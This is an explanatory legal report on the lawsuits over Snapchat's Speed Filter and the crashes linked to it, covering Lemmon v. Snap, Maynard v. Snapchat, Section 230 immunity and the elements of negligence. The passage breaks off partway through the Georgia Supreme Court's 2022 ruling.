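# Snapchat's Speed Filter litigation and liability for engagement features that lead to physical danger

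## The Speed Filter and the crashes linked to it

The Speed Filter was a feature of Snapchat, a smartphone app for sending photos and short videos that disappear after viewing. It printed the phone's speed on the picture. Snap Inc., which runs the app, introduced the filter in December 2013 and withdrew it in June 2021. Over those years, news reports and lawsuits linked it to at least four serious car crashes in the United States, in which eleven people died and one man suffered permanent brain damage.

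Two of the crashes led to lawsuits that reached appeals courts. Parents of two young men who died in Wisconsin brought *Lemmon v. Snap*, and a Georgia couple brought *Maynard v. Snapchat*. The parents and the couple accused Snap of negligent design, meaning that it did not use reasonable care in choosing how its product works. Appeals courts let the claims go forward in 2021 and 2022. Snap settled the Wisconsin case in April 2023. It settled the Georgia case in October 2026, according to Manins's *Snapchat settles lawsuit over the app's discontinued speed filter* (2026). The terms of both settlements are confidential, and no jury ever decided whether the filter caused a crash.

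The rulings have drawn attention well beyond Snapchat because many apps contain engagement features, which are parts of a product meant to make people use it more often or for longer, such as a trophy, a streak or a shareable score. The question of whether a company is liable for what such a feature tempts people to do has since arisen over social media feeds and AI chatbots.

### How the filter worked

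The filter arrived in an iPhone update a few days before Christmas 2013, along with overlays for the time and the temperature. Evan Spiegel, Snap's chief executive, called the additions a "holiday present" in an interview with The Verge, also carried in Blog of Tutorial's *Snapchat releases big new update with visual filters, Replay feature, and more* (2013). Users had to turn on the overlays in the app's settings. They then chose one by swiping left or right across a photo, according to The Next Web's *Snapchat for iOS gets a replay option, front camera flash, filters* (2013). The filter showed the device's speed at the moment of the snap, according to AppleInsider's *Snapchat for iOS adds message replays, filters, best friends in update*, so a passenger could record it as easily as a driver. TechSpot's report on the update, *Snapchat update grants the ability to replay snaps and add filters*,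 mentioned speed and added in brackets that "this sounds a bit dangerous".

Snapchat also rewarded users with streaks and trophies. A streak is a running count of the days on which two friends have both sent each other snaps. Trophies were small digital badges for doing particular things in the app. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, the federal appeals court's opinion in the Wisconsin case, Judge Wardlaw (2021) recounts the parents' allegation that Snapchat gave these rewards based on the snaps people sent, without telling them how to earn any. According to the parents' account in the trial court's earlier order, *Lemmon v. Snap* (2020), users did not know a trophy existed until they unlocked it, and guessing what might unlock one was a large part of the fun.

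The parents alleged that many users believed Snap might give a trophy for driving at 100 mph, and that others sped to find out. They did not need to show that Snap actually gave one. The New Mexico Attorney General has since attacked the same reward system on different grounds. The *Amended Complaint*, in a suit mainly about the sexual exploitation of children, alleges that streaks and trophies reward compulsive use.

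The argument that the filter encouraged speeding is roughly that it turned speed into a score, and drivers could get a more impressive picture only by going faster. A score makes round numbers into targets, and the natural one for drivers is 100 mph. The parents described a game in which the goal was to reach 100 mph, capture it and share it. The Drive's *Snapchat Drops Controversial Speed Filter in Wake of Fatal Crashes, Lawsuits* reports that police who stopped a driver at 112 mph in 2017 indicated that he was doing it "for Snapchat". Sharing matters because a dashboard shows the speed only to the people in the car, while Snapchat let drivers show it to their friends.

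Because the trophy rules are hidden, unlike a published prize list, users can learn what earns a trophy only by trying, and getting nothing at 100 mph doesn't rule out a prize at 110. To record a top speed, someone also has to operate a phone while the car is going fastest.

Any app can distract a driver, but the Speed Filter also gave people a reason to speed, even when a passenger held the phone. The lawsuits depended on this incentive.

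A moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed, so the consequences of a crash worsen faster than the speed rises. According to the lawsuit over the Georgia crash, the driver was going 107 mph on a road where the limit was 55, according to the law firm Harrell & Harrell. At 107 mph, a car has (107/55)² ≈ 3.8 times the energy it has at 55.

Snap answered that people could use the filter safely while jogging or riding a train, a boat or a Ferris wheel. In a later ruling quoted in law professor Goldman's *Does Snapchat's Speed Filter Cause Car Accidents?*, the trial court in the Wisconsin case called this "highly implausible" and said the filter realistically had no purpose except to encourage people to travel fast and record it. This seems too strong, since Snap launched the filter alongside a thermometer and a clock, and a passenger on a fast train is a believable user. But the court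 was right that Snap had added a way to share one's speed to an app used mostly by teenagers and young adults, and that it was easy to predict some of them would use it in cars.

### The four crashes

Assessing each crash means establishing whether somebody was using the filter and whether the filter is why the car was going so fast. The evidence can be much stronger on one question than on the other.

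There is strong evidence that a passenger used the filter shortly before the Wisconsin crash. On the evening of 28 May 2017, Jason Davis, 17, was driving two friends along a road in Walworth County. Landen Brown, 20, sat beside him and Hunter Morby, 17, sat in the back. According to Wardlaw's summary of the complaint, the car reached 123 mph, stayed at such speeds for several minutes, then left the road at about 113 mph and hit a tree. All three died in the resulting fire. Minutes before the crash, Brown had opened Snapchat and sent a snap with the Speed Filter on it. Wardlaw treats the snap as circumstantial evidence that the design had the effect the parents alleged, which is about right. It doesn't establish why Davis was speeding, since he might have driven that fast anyway and Brown might have used the filter only to record it.

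At about 10:15 p.m. on 10 September 2015, Christal McGee, then 19, ran into the back of Wentworth Maynard's car in Clayton County, Georgia, near Atlanta. Nobody died, but Maynard spent weeks in a coma and needs a walker or a wheelchair. Heather McCarty, one of McGee's three passengers, told reporters in 2016 that McGee had the filter open and said she was trying to hit 100 mph and post it. WSB-TV's *Snapchat faces trial over speed filter’s alleged role in Georgia crash* repeats this account. McCarty also said she had seen a reading of 113 mph.

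The digital record that could have confirmed this is missing. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Withholding phone costs young Georgian $100K in Snapchat lawsuit* (2025) reports that a judge found McGee had deliberately failed to preserve her phone, which left Snap as the only party with data about her use of the app that night. Snap says she was not using Snapchat at or around the time of the collision, but all three passengers say she was on her phone and driving over 100 mph. The speed is also slightly uncertain, since the newspaper cites the lawsuit for "at least 91 mph" while the complaint gives 107. The passengers' testimony is good evidence, and better on motive than anything in the Wisconsin case, but a jury would have had to decide whether to believe it.

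On 26 October 2016 in Tampa, Pablo Cortes III, 22, crossed the central divide in a Volkswagen and hit a minivan. Social Songbird's *More Deaths Linked to Snapchat Speed Filter* (2016), not a strong source, lists the dead as Cortes, his passenger, and a mother and two children in the minivan. The link to the filter rests on a Snapchat video posted that day, which Highway Patrol officers believed showed Cortes, according to Tom's Guide's *Parents*. NPR's *Snapchat Ends 'Speed Filter' That Critics Say Encouraged Reckless Driving* (2021) says only that the collision "reportedly involved" the filter.

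Of the four crashes, the one in Philadelphia has the weakest link to the filter. On 20 December 2015, a speeding driver hit a parked tractor-trailer, and she and two passengers died. Several people reported that she had been taking snaps of her speed minutes before the crash, but Duquesne Law's *Snapping Your Speed?* notes that nobody confirmed Snapchat's role.

There were probably more crashes linked to the filter. The Maynards claimed that Snap knew of 14 others, some fatal, involving Snapchat or its filter. But a list of crashes is a poor guide to how many the filter caused, because it doesn't account for people who used the filter without incident or people who would have sped anyway. Estimating that number would require comparing crash rates with and without the feature, as economists have done for the mobile game Pokémon Go. Nobody appears to have done this for the Speed Filter.

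The order of the crashes matters in judging what Snap could have known. By May 2017, according to the Wisconsin parents, there had been news articles about speeding for Snapchat, an online petition asking the company to act, at least three linked accidents and a lawsuit. The Maynards' crash came before the other three described above, so they had to argue that the danger was predictable from the design itself or from earlier incidents. They claimed that Snap already knew of crashes before theirs.

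### Snap's changes and its defense

Snap altered the filter several times before dropping it. It added a pop-up that read "Please, DO NOT Snap and drive". Snap told the Georgia courts that users saw this warning when they first opened the filter. NPR describes a similar warning, added in response to crashes, that appeared at every use. The second version probably replaced the first. Snap also turned the filter into a "sticker", which made it less prominent in the app.

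Snap addressed the central problem by quietly stopping users from sharing speeds above 35 mph. This removed the incentive to drive at 100 mph for a snap, while still letting joggers share their speed. Snap introduced the cap sometime between 28 May 2017, when the filter still displayed 123 mph in Wisconsin, and May 2021, when the company confirmed to NPR that the limit was in place. The filter therefore had no such limit for at least its first three years and five months. *End of road for controversial Snapchat speed filter* (The Jakarta Post, 2021) includes a statement to the news agency AFP that Snap "had previously disabled the filter at driving speeds", which is slightly different wording but presumably refers to the same change.

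In mid-June 2021, six weeks after the appeals court revived the Wisconsin parents' case, Snap announced that it was removing the Speed Filter. The company said hardly anyone used it. NPR could not establish what had prompted the decision. Joel Feldman, co-founder of the nonprofit End Distracted Driving, welcomed the removal and asked why it had taken so long.

Snap has never accepted that it encouraged unsafe driving. In September 2026, weeks before the Georgia trial was due to start, it called any such suggestion "simply wrong" and maintained that the evidence did not establish that the filter had caused the collision. It settled the next month, with a statement that no party had admitted liability. According to Manins in *Snapchat CEO Evan Spiegel must answer questions in Georgia crash lawsuit*, Snap's favorite comparison was with the car itself. The company argued that many cars can exceed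 100 mph and that no court had ever required manufacturers to prevent it, so if McGee's Mercedes was lawful, an app that displayed its speed was no worse.

The comparison to a Mercedes accounts for what a product makes possible but not for what it encourages. Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics Program at Santa Clara University, told NPR that a company should ask what a new feature allows, invites and incentivizes, and that responsibility comes in degrees accordingly. A Mercedes allows a driver to go 107 mph, but the Speed Filter is more like a Mercedes that also sends its top speed to the driver's friends.

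### What a negligence claim requires

Most people who sue over an accident in the United States sue for negligence. The claim typically has four elements, and a plaintiff must prove all four to win. Goldman's *Snapchat May Have a Duty Not to Design Dangerous Software* lists them as duty, breach, causation and damages.

Duty is a legal obligation to take care towards someone. In *Maynard v. Snapchat, Inc.*, the Georgia Supreme Court's 2022 opinion, Justice Colvin writes that a manufacturer must use reasonable care in selecting among alternative designs to reduce reasonably foreseeable risks. This duty does not cover dangers that the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected, but it can cover foreseeable misuse. Snap and the Georgia Chamber of Commerce argued that Snap owed the Maynards no duty because McGee's driving was a crime. Under Colvin's account, a third party's misuse of the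 product helps determine what was foreseeable but does not automatically cancel the duty.

Breach means falling short of that care. Courts judge designs by a risk-utility test, which compares a design's dangers with its usefulness and with the safer designs available. Georgia's many factors include how grave and how likely the danger is, how well warnings work, whether users can avoid the danger, and what a safer alternative would cost. The Speed Filter does badly on several of these. The possible harm was death, the usefulness was slight (by 2021 Snap itself described the feature as barely used), and the 35 mph cap was a cheap alternative that still allowed most innocent uses. Snap's better arguments were about likelihood and avoidability. The known crashes are few for a feature available for more than seven years, everyone knows that driving at 100 mph is dangerous, and the filter came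 with a warning.

Causation has two requirements. First, the harm must be something that would not have happened without the breach, and the doubts about Wisconsin concern this requirement. Second, the breach must be a proximate cause, meaning that it was close enough to the harm, and its results foreseeable enough, for the law to assign responsibility. Georgia's formula requires a "natural and continuous sequence, unbroken by other causes". The result must be probable, but Colvin points out that "probable" here means only "not unlikely", a much lower standard than better-than-even odds. An intervening cause, a later independent act, can break the sequence and may end an earlier party's responsibility. A driver's choice to speed is the obvious candidate, and the Georgia trial judge at first dismissed the case partly on that ground. This argument was difficult for Snap because the plaintiffs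 alleged that the filter encouraged that same choice.

Damages are money awarded to compensate for harm. Nobody doubted the harm in these cases, but the parties could disagree about who should pay for it. Apportionment divides damages among those at fault according to each one's share. Jurors in Georgia would have had to weigh the conduct of McGee, Snap, and perhaps Maynard, since the parties disputed whether Maynard could have avoided the crash by not changing lanes.

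### The stages of a civil case

A civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges what happened and why the defendant is liable. The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case at the start. The judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so early rulings are easy to misread. Colvin's opinion, for example, opens by stating as fact that McGee was using the Speed Filter when the collision occurred. The court was only assuming this to decide the motion, and Snap still denied it four years later.

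If the case survives, the two sides enter discovery, where each can demand documents and testimony from the other. Discovery is often expensive. In Georgia, Snap's representatives answered more than 1,600 questions from the Maynards' lawyers, and in 2024 the judge ordered Spiegel to answer questions under oath for up to five hours. After discovery, a defendant can ask for summary judgment, a ruling that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. A trial comes only after that. Appeals can interrupt the process, which is how the Maynards' case took ten years to get from a complaint to just before trial.

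The parties can settle at any point, and a company that has lost its motions has good reason to settle. Tom Galvin of the Digital Citizens Alliance, an advocacy group, told WSB-TV that large technology companies often settle before a case reaches a jury. As a result, the law in this area consists mostly of rulings on motions, with very few verdicts on the facts.

### Section 230

An online company can also raise Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 as a defense, which can end a case on a motion to dismiss regardless of the merits of the negligence claim. The statute's central sentence provides that no "provider or user of an interactive computer service" may be legally treated as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content ...".

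The wording depends on two definitions. An interactive computer service is essentially anything that "provides or enables computer access by multiple users to a computer server", which covers nearly every website and app, including Snapchat. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. If a user posts a damaging lie about a colleague on a forum, the colleague can sue the user, who provided the information, but not the forum for publishing it.

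The protection therefore covers only information provided by others. A company can still be liable for material it creates, and the words "in part" mean that it can share responsibility for material a user also helped create. A speed snap is hard to classify under this rule. Landen Brown took the picture and sent it, while Snap wrote the software that added the number and designed the rewards that might have made users want it. In February 2020 the trial court dismissed the Wisconsin parents' case under Section 230. The appeals court reversed the dismissal in May 2021 because the parents blamed Snap for how it had built the app, not for anything Brown had sent.

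## Lemmon v. Snap and the difference between designing and publishing

The parents of Hunter Morby and Landen Brown sued Snap in a federal trial court in California on 23 May 2019, almost two years after the crash in Walworth County, Wisconsin. According to their complaint, Brown used the Speed Filter to record a speed of 123 mph minutes before the crash, while Jason Davis was driving. The parents sought compensation for the deaths and punitive damages.

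Because a passenger held the phone, the parents had to rely on the filter's incentive to speed and could not simply blame distraction.

### The trial court's two dismissals

Judge Michael Fitzgerald dismissed the first complaint on 30 October 2019 but let the parents rewrite it. *Snapchat Temporarily Defeats Another Case Over Its Speed Filter* (Goldman, 2020) reports that Fitzgerald declined to rule that the harm was unforeseeable, since the parents alleged that users treated the 100 mph snap as a game and that some had crashed while playing it. He called causation a "close call" and decided it against the parents because they had not tied the use of the filter closely enough in time to the crash. On Section 230, he could not yet tell whether the filter was more like a dropdown menu or a blank text box.

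The menu and the text box come from *Roommates.com*, a 2008 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Roommates.com matched people renting out rooms with people looking for rooms. It required subscribers to answer questions about their sex, family status and sexual orientation, and the court held that the site was partly responsible for the resulting discriminatory content. The site kept its immunity for an empty "Additional Comments" box because it had not told anyone what to write there. Courts call features like this box "neutral tools". In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a man had used a site to find a heroin seller and later died of an overdose. The site recommended groups to its users and notified them of new posts, and the Ninth Circuit treated these features as neutral tools.

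The parents filed an amended complaint in November 2019. Fitzgerald dismissed *Lemmon v. Snap* on 25 February 2020, this time without a chance to amend. He treated the Speed Filter like the text box, calling it "essentially a speedometer tool" that worked at any speed and let the user choose what speed to record. The parents did not allege that Snap had asked for fast snaps or awarded trophies for them. Snap had also warned users against using the filter while driving, when they first opened it and again when their speed passed 15 mph.

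The 15 mph warning helps Snap less than Fitzgerald thought. It means the app could already detect when someone was probably in a vehicle, and Snap chose to display a message instead of switching the filter off.

Fitzgerald's better argument was that users sped only because they wanted a fast snap to share. The parents said they were not complaining about any post, but he concluded that they really wanted to hold Snap responsible for failing to regulate what people posted. He did not think it mattered that the injury happened on a road, since a California court had applied Section 230 to sexual assaults by people whom the victims had met through MySpace. The Ninth Circuit had also told judges to resolve close cases in favor of immunity, so that websites would not face "death by ten thousand duck-bites". A Georgia appeals court had denied Snap immunity over the same filter in 2018, but Fitzgerald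 gave that ruling little weight because it did not discuss the neutral-tool cases.

In *Snapchat's Speed Filter Protected by Section 230*, Goldman found the order persuasive and thought it had a good chance of surviving an appeal. He worried that without such a rule every plaintiff would claim that some tool had motivated users to misbehave. The filter was neutral in that it could record any speed, but he conceded that anyone who thought about it for half a second would expect people to use it mostly for high-speed snaps.

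### The three questions in the Barnes test

The parents appealed, and a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal on 4 May 2021. Judge Wardlaw, who wrote the opinion in *Lemmon v. Snap*, applied a test from the court's 2009 decision in *Barnes v. Yahoo!*.

Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had created fake Yahoo profiles of her with nude photographs, and Yahoo did not respond to her repeated requests to remove them, as Internet Law Treatise's *Barnes v. Yahoo!, Inc* recounts. She sued, claiming that Yahoo had undertaken to remove the profiles and did so negligently, and that it had broken a promise to her. The court barred the negligence claim but allowed the one based on the promise, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2009). Kachmar (2009) quotes the court's reasoning that a plaintiff cannot escape Section 230 "by changing the name of the theory from defamation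 to negligence". Judges have to decide whether the duty comes from the defendant's role as a publisher, which includes removing profiles, or from another source, such as a promise, which can bind anyone who makes it.

Under the Barnes test, a company is immune only if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

1. Does the company provide or use an interactive computer service?
2. Does the plaintiff's claim treat the company as a publisher or speaker?
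3. Did somebody else provide the information that the claim is about?

Everyone agreed that the answer to the first question was yes. Wardlaw answered no to the other two, and either answer alone would have defeated the defense.

Wardlaw's answer on publishing is surprising because Fitzgerald had understood the parents to concede that point and to dispute only who provided the information. She disagreed that they had conceded it, although she noted that their arguments "could have benefited from greater analytic exposition". She added that the panel could decide the question anyway, because it was purely legal and Snap had addressed it. Lawyers now cite the case mostly for the distinction between designing and publishing, which rests on an argument the parents had barely developed.

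### A designer's duty and a publisher's duty

Wardlaw compared the duties of publishers and manufacturers. A publisher reviews material, perhaps edits it, and decides whether to publish or withdraw it. A manufacturer must avoid designing a product that poses an unreasonable risk of injury, and under the Wisconsin precedent she cited, it must anticipate reasonable misuses as well as uses. Companies that act solely as publishers generally have no such duty. The parents accused Snap of breaching the manufacturer's duty through a defective design that combined the Speed Filter with a reward system whose rules users did not know.

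The two duties differ in what a company must do to comply. If somebody posts a lie about a colleague, the site can help only by finding the post and removing it. Wardlaw reasoned that Snap could have met its alleged duty "without altering the content that Snapchat's users generate". For example, without looking at anyone's messages, it could have disabled the filter at driving speeds, as it later did, or announced that no trophy depended on speed.

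"Without altering the content" is a little too strong, because a 35 mph cap would have prevented Brown from making a snap that showed 123 mph. But a cap applies before the user has created anything and applies to every user equally, so Snap would not be judging what anyone had to say. I think this is the sounder version of Wardlaw's point, and it is enough to distinguish the parents' claim from a complaint about moderation.

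Snap objected that the claim still depended on people using Snapchat to send their speed to others. Wardlaw accepted that transmitting Brown's snap could be a "but-for" cause of the deaths, meaning they would not have happened without it. But Snap's whole business is publishing what users make, so publishing is a but-for cause of almost everything the company is involved in. If that were enough for immunity, Snap could hardly be liable for anything. The Ninth Circuit had already rejected the same argument in *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a case about a website's failure to warn its users.

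This also answers Fitzgerald's argument about motive, because Section 230 depends on whether the claim treats the company as a publisher, not on whether publishing helped cause the harm. He may well have been right that nobody would speed for a snap they could not share, but that would only show that publishing was one of the causes.

### Why the filter was Snap's own work

As for who provided the information, Wardlaw wrote that Snap had "indisputably" designed both the filter and the reward system. The parents blamed Snap only for these. In their amended complaint, they expressly disclaimed anything else, stating that "no one is harmed by the post" and that the danger was the speeding.

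Snap relied on the neutral-tool cases, but Wardlaw read them as deciding only that a company offering a neutral tool does not become the author of what people make with it. The company can still be liable for the tool itself, provided the plaintiff does not blame it for what other people made. The mother's claim in *Dyroff* depended on other users' posts about heroin, whereas the parents' claim in *Lemmon* would survive even if Brown had never sent a snap.

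Snap also cited a remark in *Dyroff* that a website's tools were "not content in and of themselves". Wardlaw explained that Section 230 would not protect Snap whether or not the filter was content. The section protects companies only from claims about content that others provide. If the filter is content, Snap created it, and otherwise the parents' claim involves no content at all.

### Footnote 4

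The parents still had to prove that the filter affected how Davis drove, and their best evidence was a snap Brown had sent. In footnote 4 of the opinion, the court explained that they could use it as circumstantial evidence that the design had the effect they alleged, because they did not fault Snap for publishing it. They could not, however, fault Snap for publishing other users' snaps, such as those of "friends speeding dangerously", even if these had given the boys the idea of speeding.

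This makes it harder to tell a realistic story about why teenagers speed. Suppose Brown had spent the weeks before the crash looking at friends' snaps of 105 and 110 mph. Those snaps might be a better explanation than the hope of a trophy for why he wanted a snap of 123. Under footnote 4, the parents could argue that he wanted to impress his friends with a high speed, since the filter made that possible, but they could not hold Snap responsible for showing him the speeds he was trying to beat. Because the same people send and receive snaps on the app, a jury would struggle to separate these two motives.

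Other people's speeding snaps would also be good evidence that Snap knew how people were using the filter, but the footnote is less clear about whether plaintiffs can use them this way. It ends by ruling out "attempting to hold Snap liable using such evidence", which a defense lawyer could read as excluding the snaps altogether. A better reading is that it excludes them only when a plaintiff blames them for tempting someone to speed, since using them to prove what Snap knew doesn't involve blaming Snap for publishing anything.

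### What the Ninth Circuit left undecided

The judges decided only that Section 230 did not bar the claim. Wardlaw described a manufacturer's duty to contrast it with a publisher's, but she did not hold that Snap owed that duty to the boys. She treated the suit as a products claim because the parents had framed it as one, and did not separately examine whether the law should regard an app as a product. She also did not decide whether the filter was defective.

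Snap asked the panel to uphold the dismissal anyway, arguing that the parents had not adequately alleged causation. Wardlaw declined because Fitzgerald had not ruled on causation in his second dismissal and would apparently have let the parents amend again if that had been the only problem. He also had not decided whether Wisconsin and California law differed on causation, or which applied.

### Criticism of the ruling

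Goldman's main complaint in *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter* is that the opinion supports two readings. On the broad reading, Section 230 never applies when a plaintiff alleges a defective design. On the narrow reading, which Goldman considered more likely, Section 230 still applies when the alleged defect causes harm through what other users post. The opinion fairly clearly rules out the broad reading. Footnote 4 would make no sense under it, and Wardlaw wrote that companies can be liable for neutral tools only "so long as plaintiffs' claims do not blame them" for what others generate.

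Goldman's more serious objection was that the court had disregarded the filter's only purpose, helping people make content. He is right about the purpose, but a tool for making content can injure someone before any content exists. If a company sold a selfie stick that gave people electric shocks, nobody would attribute the injury to the photos. The Speed Filter is a harder case because the injury came through a person's decision to speed, and the wish to share was part of that decision. That seems to me more a reason for courts to examine causation closely than a reason for immunity.

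He also offered hypothetical cases to show where the reasoning might lead. In one, YouTube creates a category for "urbexing" (exploring abandoned buildings), and a property owner sues it for encouraging trespass. YouTube made the category, so the owner could try to rely on *Lemmon*. But most of the temptation would come from other people's videos, which cannot be a basis for liability under footnote 4. In another, a business sues eBay because employees steal equipment to resell there. The obvious remedy would be for eBay to screen its listings, which is a publisher's task, so Section 230 should apply.

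Goldman's TikTok example is the most difficult. A user hurts himself and a bystander while filming a stunt that he never posts, and argues that TikTok encourages stunts because they get more views. If he means that other people's popular stunt videos inspired him, he should lose. If he means that TikTok designed a public score that rewards danger, his claim is much closer to the parents' claim. But TikTok counts views on cooking videos too, whereas the Speed Filter measured only speed. *Lemmon* does not specify how closely a feature must be connected to a particular danger, and Goldman was right to expect lawsuits over that question.

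He was less fair to Wardlaw when he accused her of attacking a straw man. He pointed out that nobody thinks Section 230 blocks all claims, since the statute excludes several kinds, including federal criminal prosecutions. But her sentence about "absolute immunity" was specifically about claims over neutral tools, and Snap came close to arguing for absolute immunity from them.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, strongly supports Section 230 but agreed with the ruling. It read the case narrowly, to mean that a company can be liable for harm that comes from its own speech or conduct but stays immune when the harm comes from what users post. EFF concluded that the decision would not push companies to censor users.

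The opinion supports EFF's reading better than the broad one. Wardlaw repeatedly separated the parents' claim from anything users created, and Snap could reduce its risk by changing the filter without deleting any posts. But EFF somewhat oversimplifies the facts by treating the harm as independent of other users' speech, because the filter's appeal depended on having an audience. The claim avoided Section 230 partly because the parents chose not to blame Snap for that audience's own snaps. Goldman called this choice a "key admission" and thought it would limit the ruling's use, because most plaintiffs want to sue over published content.

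Goldman also predicted that the parents would probably lose anyway. At the time, a Georgia appeals court had held that Snap owed no duty to the people injured in that state's case. He noted that Roommates.com and Internet Brands had each lost on Section 230 but won on other grounds after years of expense. He argued that everyone is better off if a doomed case fails early. That is a fair point about cost, but a judge can also dismiss a weak negligence claim early for lack of duty or causation, as Fitzgerald did with the first complaint in 2019. Immunity is useful to companies mainly because it also ends claims that might otherwise succeed.

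### The case after the reversal

The prediction was wrong. In March 2022 the Georgia Supreme Court reversed the ruling on duty. On 31 March, Fitzgerald refused to dismiss the Wisconsin parents' case. Goldman reports that Fitzgerald thought his earlier ruling had already settled the question of duty. But in 2019 he had said only that he could not declare the harm unforeseeable as a matter of law, which is weaker than finding that Snap owed a duty.

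On causation, Fitzgerald relied on the allegations that Snapchat gave trophies for unknown achievements, that the filter let users share their speed, and that the boys had used it within minutes of the crash. The filter measured only speed, so a user hunting for a trophy would plausibly try going faster. He added that the design appeared to encourage reckless driving even without rewards. Snap cited cases in which courts had refused to hold Apple liable for drivers distracted by FaceTime video calls. Fitzgerald distinguished them because the parents alleged that the filter encouraged speeding, rather than just distracting drivers.

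MediaPost's *Snapchat Must Face Claim That Speed Filter Caused Fatal Car Crash* quotes him as finding the causal connection "strong" because the crash happened while the filter was in use. This overstates the allegation, because the complaint put the snap minutes before the crash, and a car at 120 mph covers two miles a minute. The gap matters because a driver may speed up for a picture and then keep speeding for other reasons.

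Fitzgerald's view of the filter changed a great deal in two years. In 2020 he described it as a neutral speedometer that people could use at low or high speeds. In 2022 he could see no realistic purpose for it except recording high speeds. The descriptions differ partly because he was answering a different legal question, since a tool can be neutral under the Section 230 cases and still encourage people to do something dangerous. But in 2020 he had also relied on Snap's warnings as evidence that the company discouraged snapping while driving, which is hard to reconcile with his later view that the design itself encouraged reckless driving.

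The 2022 ruling let the parents try to prove their allegations. Goldman suggested that Snap might settle in response, although he thought it still had strong defenses to raise at summary judgment. Snap settled confidentially in April 2023, which Manins mentions in one sentence of her report on the Georgia case.

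## Maynard v. Snapchat from the 2015 crash to the 2026 settlement

The Georgia case began three years before the Wisconsin parents sued Snap and continued for three and a half years after they settled. It went further into negligence law than the Wisconsin case, in which the Ninth Circuit decided only that Section 230 did not protect Snap. The Georgia courts had to decide whether Snap owed a duty to a stranger whom one of its users hit, and whether that user's criminal driving relieved the company of responsibility.

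### The crash on Tara Boulevard

The most detailed account of the crash comes from Heather McCarty, who was pregnant and riding in the back seat of Christal McGee's car. Judge Ray quotes her affidavit in *Maynard et al. v. Snapchat, Inc* (2018), a Court of Appeals of Georgia decision. McCarty noticed the car accelerating, looked up and saw McGee holding a phone that showed about 80 mph and climbing. When she asked McGee to slow down, McGee answered that she only wanted to reach 100 mph for Snapchat and was "about to post it". McCarty kept pleading with her, but the speed on the phone reached 113 mph before McGee eased off the accelerator. Just then, a car pulled out of an apartment complex.

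The driver was Wentworth Maynard. According to the complaint, he had turned onto the road in the same direction as McGee, and she ran into the back of his SUV at about 107 mph. That is consistent with the 113 mph figure, since a car slowing from 113 could easily be doing 107 a moment later. Maynard's lawyer told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that Maynard spent two months in hospital and inpatient rehabilitation and has needed care and supervision ever since.

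After the crash, McGee posted a picture of herself, injured, on Snapchat with the words "lucky to be alive". In 2018 she pleaded no contest to a criminal charge of serious injury by vehicle. But she denied speeding or using Snapchat at the wheel, according to WSB-TV.

### The 2018 ruling on Section 230

Maynard and his wife, Karen, sued McGee and Snap in Spalding County in April 2016. In January 2017 Judge Josh Thacker dismissed the claims against Snap under Section 230, which left only the claims against McGee, as Claims Journal (2017) reported. He regarded Snap as merely the publisher of its users' content. The Court of Appeals reversed his decision on 5 June 2018.

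Ray answered that there was no such content. The Maynards did not claim that McGee had posted a snap before she crashed. Snap cited rulings that protected Backpage, a classified-advertising site sued by trafficking victims, and Twitter, sued by the family of a murdered contractor for letting terrorists open accounts. Ray distinguished these cases because the harm in them came from what other people had published. Immunity did not apply to Snap "because there was no third-party user content published".

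This reason is weak because it depends on McGee not having posted a snap. If she had posted one at 95 mph and then sped up to get a better one, she would have had the same incentive to speed, but Snap could have replied that a user had published something. Ray's stronger reason was that the Maynards blamed Snap for its own conduct in creating the filter. The Ninth Circuit decided *Lemmon* on much the same ground three years later.

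### The 2020 ruling that Snap owed no duty

The Maynards then amended their complaint to make one main claim against Snap, for negligence. The trial court dismissed the amended complaint too. It held that Snap had no duty to design its app to stop McGee from driving dangerously, and that her driving broke the causal chain between the filter and the injury. The appeals court considered only duty, and on 30 October 2020 it agreed with the trial court, two to one.

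Presiding Judge Doyle wrote the Court of Appeals of Georgia's majority opinion in *Maynard et al. v. Snapchat, Inc* (2020). She began with the general rules that Georgia law imposes no duty towards "all the world" to avoid unreasonable risks, and that nobody has to control another person's conduct without a special relationship to that person or to the victim. Manufacturers must make products reasonably safe for foreseeable uses, but Doyle held that this duty does not extend to cases where a third party wrongs somebody by intentionally misusing the product.

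She added that the filter was "use-neutral", since it worked just as well on an airplane or in a traffic jam. The complaint cited the filter's attractiveness but no specific reward for going faster. Georgia's legislature had chosen to deal with phones in cars by regulating drivers, most recently with a 2018 law that forbids them to hold a phone.

Doyle's most interesting comparison was with a Texas case in which a mechanic test-driving a Cadillac lost control and killed a man who was in his own front yard. The plaintiff pointed to an advertisement that described the car passing 100 mph and approaching 150, but added that of course the reader "wouldn't really do this". The Texas court found that General Motors had no duty to control the driver. This is a better comparison for Snap than the fact that cars can go fast, because the advertisement did tempt people to speed. However, General Motors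 didn't reward drivers for reaching 150 mph.

Chief Judge McFadden dissented. He thought the new technology raised no new legal questions, because Georgia's existing law on defective designs already covered foreseeable misuse. He also objected that the majority's distinction between intentional and accidental misuse did not fit the facts, since McGee misused the app on purpose but the immediate cause of the collision was her negligent driving. His objection applies to almost every crash that involves a phone, because drivers choose to use their phones but don't intend to crash. Under the majority's rule, the outcome would depend on whether a judge focused on the phone use or the driving.

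### Foreseeable misuse in the 2022 decision

The Supreme Court of Georgia reversed the ruling by five votes to two on 15 March 2022, in *Maynard et al. v. Snapchat, Inc*. Justice Colvin separated the lower court majority's rule into its parts and found no support in Georgia law for any of them.

Colvin rejected the view that a manufacturer has no duty when the misuse is intentional, relying on a 2001 case about a woman who was hurt when she fell against a ski exercise machine that nobody was using. The court had held in that case that a design claim depends on whether the maker could foresee the risk, and that judges did not need to sort uses into proper use, misuse and abnormal use. Colvin also rejected the view that the duty disappears when somebody other than the victim was using the product. Georgia courts had already recognized claims by a person who washed the clothes of a worker exposed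 to asbestos, and by the widow of a man killed by a truck with no back-up alarm.

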